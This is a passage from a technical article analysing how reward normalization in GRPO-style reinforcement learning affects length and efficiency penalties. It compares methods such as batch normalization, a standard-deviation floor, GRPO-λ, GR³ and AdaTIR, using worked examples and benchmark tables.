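The weight λ now means the same thing in every group. With a plain policy gradient, the average update follows the gradient of the expected value of c + λe, so training trades correctness against efficiency at the rate set by λ. In group A, efficiency still has as little weight relative to correctness as under ordinary GRPO, but raising λ has a predictable effect. At λ = 0.5, the gap is 0.30 in both groups, and the longest answers in group B get −0.15, whereas ordinary GRPO gives them −1.34 at any weight.

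Kassenaar and colleagues use mean-centring alone to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that chooses one of three modes at the start of each response. A correct answer in the NoThink mode earns up to 1.3 but loses value with every token. In the Short mode it earns up to 1.2 and loses value more slowly, and in the Long mode it earns 1 at any length. For correct answers, NoThink gives the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, Short up to about 3,000, and Long beyond that. A very short correct answer can earn up to 0.3 more than a long one, so this reward puts considerably more weight on brevity than λ = 0.1 does.

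If all eight rollouts choose the same mode, mean-centring cancels any extra reward for that mode, and the model can get stuck in it. Kassenaar and colleagues therefore add a correction after centring that raises the advantage of right answers in rarely used modes and lowers the advantage of wrong answers in overused ones.

Averaged over three training runs, the model's answers on MATH-500 shrank from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens, while accuracy fell from 79.6 to 78.2 percent. On the easier GSM8K, answers shrank by 76 percent. Answers to easy problems can evidently become much shorter with mean-centring, but the modes, their token caps and the correction all contributed, so the runs don't isolate the effect of dropping the division. The RLOO-LP sweep described earlier, in which length and accuracy both fell as the weight rose, is more informative about that effect.

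The tool-calling runs in *GDPO* are evidence against removing the division by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues report that without it, the format reward failed to converge and benchmark results did not improve. The rewards' different ranges, −3 to 3 for correctness and 0 to 1 for format, may explain the failure to converge. If half a group's rollouts score 3 on correctness and half score −3, subtracting the mean gives advantages of ±3. If only format varies, with half scoring 1 and half scoring 0, the advantages are ±0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both ±1. Without that division, the advantages from correctness are six times as large, and training does little to teach the format.

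So the magnification that causes trouble with brevity was probably useful for format. A model should learn a required format completely and cannot overdo it. But a constant push towards shorter answers can easily go too far, because it has no natural stopping point before accuracy suffers.

### Dividing by the batch's standard deviation

*DLER* (Liu et al.) subtracts each group's own mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Every group then has the same divisor, so the efficiency gap is the same in group A as in group B. The size of that gap depends on what else is in the batch.

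| Groups like A in the batch (the rest like B) | Gap in both groups |
|---|---|
| All | 0.11 |
| Half | 0.16 |
| One in ten | 0.36 |
| One in a hundred | 1.05 |
| None | 2.68 |

A single easy prompt no longer gets a magnified efficiency signal, but the magnification returns if nearly every prompt becomes easy. Dynamic sampling prevents this if it filters groups by accuracy. Mean-centring alone does not fully prevent magnification either, because Adam and AdamW, the usual optimizers for these models, divide each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. The steps may therefore not be small even if all the gradients are small over a long stretch of training.

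Liu and colleagues compared group and batch normalization on a 7-billion-parameter model. With group normalization, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling as answers got shorter. With batch normalization, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3 percent higher, with answers of similar length. However, their reward was either 0 or 1, with a 4,000-token limit, and contained no small bonus for group normalization to magnify, so the improvement must have another cause.

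They attribute it to noise, arguing that a tighter token limit raises the variance of the reward and so biases GRPO's advantages. As evidence, they report an average "advantage variance" of 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 0.40 with a limit of 4,000. A 0/1 reward has a variance of at most 0.25, or 0.27 if one divides by G − 1, so these figures cannot be variances of the rewards. If they are variances of normalized advantages, every group with any variation contributes about 1 and every uniform group contributes 0. The figures would then be the shares of groups with varying rewards, and the tighter limit would have produced more groups that GRPO can learn from, not noisier ones. This reading also fits the share of all-zero groups mentioned earlier, nearly half at the start of training.

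In a second experiment, which is closer to the case of an added bonus, Liu and colleagues combined their whole recipe with several graded penalties, including the LASER bonus. The model trained with that bonus was more accurate than the models LASER's developers had released, and its responses were of similar length or shorter. The recipe also includes a higher clipping limit and dynamic sampling, so batch normalization may explain only part of the improvement.

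### A floor under the standard deviation

Alibaba's MAI Team takes a different approach in *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), which describes a model that plans tasks on a phone and carries them out through tool calls. It keeps group normalization but stops the divisor from becoming too small:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\max\left(\sigma_R,\ \sqrt{p_{\text{high}}(1-p_{\text{high}})}\right) + \varepsilon}$$

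Here p_high is a threshold for the group's pass rate. The square root is the standard deviation that correctness alone would have in a group whose pass rate equals p_high.

The floor and the efficiency penalty apply only to groups at or above the threshold. Groups below it train on correctness alone, except that rollouts in groups below a second, lower threshold earn extra reward for verified partial progress.

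With an illustrative threshold of 0.9, the floor is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. The rewards in group B have a standard deviation of only 0.022, so the floor replaces it as the divisor and the gap drops from 2.68 to 0.06/0.3 = 0.20. Halving λ now halves the gap. Group A has a pass rate of 0.5, so its rollouts receive no penalty and the gap is zero.

The floor also keeps the gap from jumping when a group has no wrong answers left. In the earlier example with sixteen rollouts, the gap rose from 0.24 with fifteen right answers to 3.25 with sixteen. With a floor of 0.3, it is 0.20 in both cases.

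Raising the threshold to delay the efficiency penalty has the side effect of making the penalty stronger once it applies. A higher threshold lowers the floor, because correctness varies little in groups with very high pass rates. At a threshold of 0.99, the floor is about 0.1 and the gap in group B is 0.60, which triples the penalty's strength. The progress reward has no floor, so its weight cancels in an all-wrong group, just as λ does in ordinary GRPO. That may be harmless, since the group has nothing else to learn from.

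The MAI Team rejected separate normalization because it changes the effective weights and can reorder rollouts, as in the length-limit example at the end of the previous section. A floor cannot change the order, because every rollout in the group is still divided by the same number.

Every few updates, a language model sets the thresholds and weights within fixed ranges, based on recent training statistics and results on a separate development set.

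On a 27-billion-parameter model across four training environments, the full method matched the training accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning and used 32.5 percent fewer output tokens at the last plotted step. Without the floor, answers became even shorter, but accuracy levelled off well below the other runs. This ablation bears directly on the amplification argument because the runs with and without the floor share a reward design and differ in the divisor. The evidence is limited, however, because the curves show training accuracy. The controller also reacts to each run's own results, so the two runs may have ended up with different weights and thresholds too.

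### Penalizing length only where most answers are right

*Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (Dai, Liu and Si, 2025) had already tied the length penalty to the pass rate. Its method, GRPO-λ, ranks the groups in each batch by pass rate and applies the penalty only to the top fifth. All other groups get 0/1 rewards. The λ in the name is the fraction of groups that receive the penalty, not the efficiency weight.

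The method was designed to prevent a collapse in accuracy. In a run that trained Qwen3-8B with sixteen rollouts per prompt and the RLOO-LP length penalty at a weight of 0.2, accuracy began to fall sharply after about 40 steps.

| Training | Average accuracy, five benchmarks | Average length | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 100% | 74.1% / 15,326 tokens |
| Correctness only | 82.3% | 98% | 72.7% / 15,154 |
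| Length penalty, before the collapse | 81.9% | 55% | 71.9% / 9,266 |
| Length penalty, as many steps as GRPO-λ | 68.5% | 10% | 32.1% / 2,037 |
| GRPO-λ | 83.4% | 53% | 74.4% / 8,714 |

The damage was concentrated on hard problems. On GSM8K, the collapsed model still scored 94.6 percent with an average of 250 tokens. Stopping the ordinary length penalty early would have given most of the benefit of GRPO-λ, but a developer would have to notice when to stop.

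GRPO-λ does not remove the magnification in all-correct groups, because it still divides by each group's standard deviation. It keeps the length penalty in the groups where the magnification is strongest and drops it where the magnification is weakest. If group B is in the top fifth, its gap is still 2.68. However, the method limits how many groups receive the penalty. If 40 percent of a batch were all-correct, half of those groups would fall outside the top fifth and have no effect. A prompt whose answers have become too short to be reliable also loses its place in the top fifth, so the penalty no longer applies to it.

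However, magnification may not explain how the collapse began. Dai and colleagues chose prompts that the untrained model answered correctly two to six times out of eight. Even at a success rate of 75 percent, the top of that range, only 1 percent of groups of sixteen are all-correct. Either success rates rose quickly during those 40 steps, or the penalty had much of its effect in mixed groups. The second possibility is realistic, because in group A their penalty produces a gap of 0.26, more than twice that of a bonus with λ = 0.1.

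On a hard batch, the top fifth of groups may include some in which half the answers are wrong, and a fixed-fraction rule still penalizes them. An absolute threshold avoids this problem.

A variant of *DLER* adjusts the token limit to how often the model answers a prompt correctly, instead of switching a penalty on and off. The limit is 2,000 tokens for prompts the model answers correctly more than half the time and 4,000 for the rest. Liu and colleagues trained their finished models this way for another 150 steps. The smaller model's average length fell from 2,466 to 2,106 tokens with no loss of accuracy on AIME 2024. The larger model's average length fell from 2,405 to 2,167 tokens, but its AIME accuracy dropped from 55.6 to 53.9 percent.

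### Multiplying instead of adding

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* proposes GR³, which multiplies the task reward R by a factor that shrinks with length:

$$\hat R_i = \frac{R_i}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

Here ℓ_i is the answer's length, ℓ̄ is the average length in the group, and α sets the strength of the length penalty. With α = 0.33, the paper's value for mathematics, a correct answer of average length has a reward of 0.75, and one twice as long has a reward of 0.60.

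For 0/1 rewards, this scaling is equivalent to a gated penalty, as noted in the paper's appendix. The paper's main objection to adding a length term is that a model can gain reward through brevity alone, which gating also prevents.

Multiplication also doesn't remove the difference between groups A and B. If the wrong answers in group A also average 4,000 tokens, the gap between the shortest and longest right answers is 0.59, about what a gated bonus with λ = 0.67 would give. The gap in group B is again 2.68. GR³ avoids the group B result because it discards groups in which every answer earns the maximum.

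The developer chooses α in a short trial at the start of training. The rule is that a right answer of average length must not score below the group's mean:

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha} \ge \text{mean of } \hat R$$

The trial measures how often this rule holds for several values of α, and the developer picks the largest value for which it holds at least 99.9 percent of the time. For example, suppose fifteen right answers take 3,000 tokens each and one wrong answer reaches the 16,384-token cap. At α = 0.33, a right answer of average length would earn 0.752, which is above the group mean of 0.745, so the rule holds. At α = 1, it would earn 0.50, which is below the group mean of 0.53, so the rule fails.

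The table gives accuracy and average tokens for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% / 13,213 | 39.4% / 14,032 | 92.1% / 3,994 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 57.1% / 11,079 | 44.7% / 12,540 | 92.1% / 5,006 |
| GR³ | 60.1% / 7,923 | 46.9% / 8,582 | 94.0% / 1,764 |
| DLER | 49.5% / 3,272 | 35.6% / 3,288 | 93.2% / 1,650 |

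GR³ cut the length of MATH-500 answers by 65 percent relative to correctness-only training, without using any all-correct groups. With a large enough weight, mixed groups can supply all the pressure to shorten answers that a developer needs. The gain is less clear on programming. On LiveCodeBench, the 7-billion-parameter model used about a third fewer tokens than under GRPO but scored 41.6 percent instead of 42.4. The comparison with DLER also needs some care, because DLER reports 55.6 percent on AIME 2024 for the same model.

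Multiplication matters when rewards are fractions, as in chat training, where a reward model scores each answer and no clear line separates right from wrong. The paper also tested versions that penalized length only above some score. All of them ended with lower task rewards than ordinary GRPO and answers shorter than the untrained model's.

On the Arena-Hard chat benchmark, GRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled the length of its answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. GR³ reached 92.8 with answers of 1,178 tokens. Yet it used an α of only 0.00133, so answers of 0.4 and 1.6 times the average length differ in reward by about 0.0016, which looks far too small to halve answer length.

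Dividing by the standard deviation could explain it. The chat reward compares each answer with a reference answer and applies an S-shaped curve to the result, so the scores can bunch together near 1 as the model improves. The length factor shifts advantages by about 0.016 when the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1, but by about 1.4 when the standard deviation is 0.001. The filter for all-correct groups would not remove these groups, because their scores are close but not equal. The paper reports that length rose and then fell once performance had levelled off, as one would expect if the length signal grew while the scores converged.

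### Clipping the efficiency advantage

Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, normalize correctness and tool use separately, as in the previous section, but then limit the efficiency advantage to slightly less than the correctness advantage:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{acc}} + 0.9\,c_i\,\mathrm{clip}\left(A_i^{\text{eff}},\,-b_i,\,b_i\right), \qquad b_i = 0.99\,|A_i^{\text{acc}}| + 0.0001$$

The clip function replaces any value outside the range from −b_i to b_i with the nearest endpoint. The penalty applies only to right answers in groups where more than a fifth of the answers are right. A right answer in a mixed group therefore always keeps a positive advantage, however inefficient it is.

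In group A, with length in place of tool calls, the four right answers get +1.15, +0.54, +0.11 and +0.11, and the wrong ones get −1. The gap between the shortest and longest right answers is 1.04, nine times as large as under ordinary GRPO. Clipping also gives the two longest right answers the same value.

In group B, the correctness advantages are all zero, so the clipping range shrinks to ±0.0001 and no advantage exceeds 0.00009. Efficiency pressure is therefore strong while a group is mixed and nearly disappears once every answer is correct, which is the reverse of the pattern with the summed reward. Fang and Sun describe the efficiency signal as guiding the model once it has mastered accuracy, but a signal this small can hardly guide it while the batch contains mixed groups.

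The model still learned to almost stop using tools on easy questions. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model called a code interpreter 0.02 times per question, compared with 0.83 under correctness-only GRPO, and accuracy rose from 91.0 to 92.8 percent. On AIME 2024, calls fell from 2.02 to 1.45 and accuracy rose from 33.8 to 37.1 percent. On AMC 2023, accuracy fell from 74.7 to 72.3 percent. Like the GR³ results, these runs suggest that mixed groups are enough to teach efficiency if it carries substantial weight in them.

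An ablation with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, limited to one tool call per problem, compares clipping with simply adding the same penalty to the reward.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only | 26.7% / 0.90 calls | 26.7% / 0.97 calls |
| Penalty added to the reward | 30.0% / 0.33 | 20.0% / 0.27 |
| Clipped efficiency advantage | 33.3% / 0.50 | 26.7% / 0.70 |

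Each AIME has 30 problems, so clipping beat the added penalty by one problem on the first and two on the second. The drop in tool use is clearer than the difference in scores. Adding the penalty had a strong effect, which doesn't fit the claim that correctness outweighs it.

The run with the added penalty also broke down near step 1,100, when its gradients suddenly became very large. Fang and Sun attribute this to rollouts with unusual numbers of tool calls, which they say produced outsized advantages. That explanation is hard to accept because a rollout can make only zero calls or one. Also, no normalized advantage can exceed 3.87 in a group of sixteen, the size they used in their main experiments.

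### The remedies side by side

The table lists the gap between the shortest and longest right answers under each method. For comparison, the second column gives the average gap between right and wrong answers in group A. HDPO and GDPO, the two main methods that normalize rewards separately, use an efficiency weight of 0.15. The rows that depend on the batch assume that half of the batch's groups are like A and half are like B.

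| Method | Right minus wrong, group A | Efficiency gap, group A (mixed) | Efficiency gap, group B (all-correct) | All-wrong group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, summed reward | 2.00 | 0.11 | 2.68 | None if gated, otherwise as in B |
| Mean-centring only | 1.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | None if gated, otherwise as in B |
| Batch normalization | 2.82 | 0.16 | 0.16 | None if gated, otherwise about as in B |
| Floor, threshold 0.9 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.20 | No efficiency signal, only progress |
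| GRPO-λ, A outside the top fifth | 2.00 | 0 | 2.68 in the top fifth, otherwise 0 | None |
| GR³, α = 0.33 | 1.98 | 0.59 | Group discarded (2.68 if kept) | None |
| AdaTIR | 1.48 | 1.04 | 0.0002 | None |
| HDPO | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | None |
| GDPO, gated bonus | 2.80 | 0.38 | 0.50 | None if gated, otherwise about as in B |
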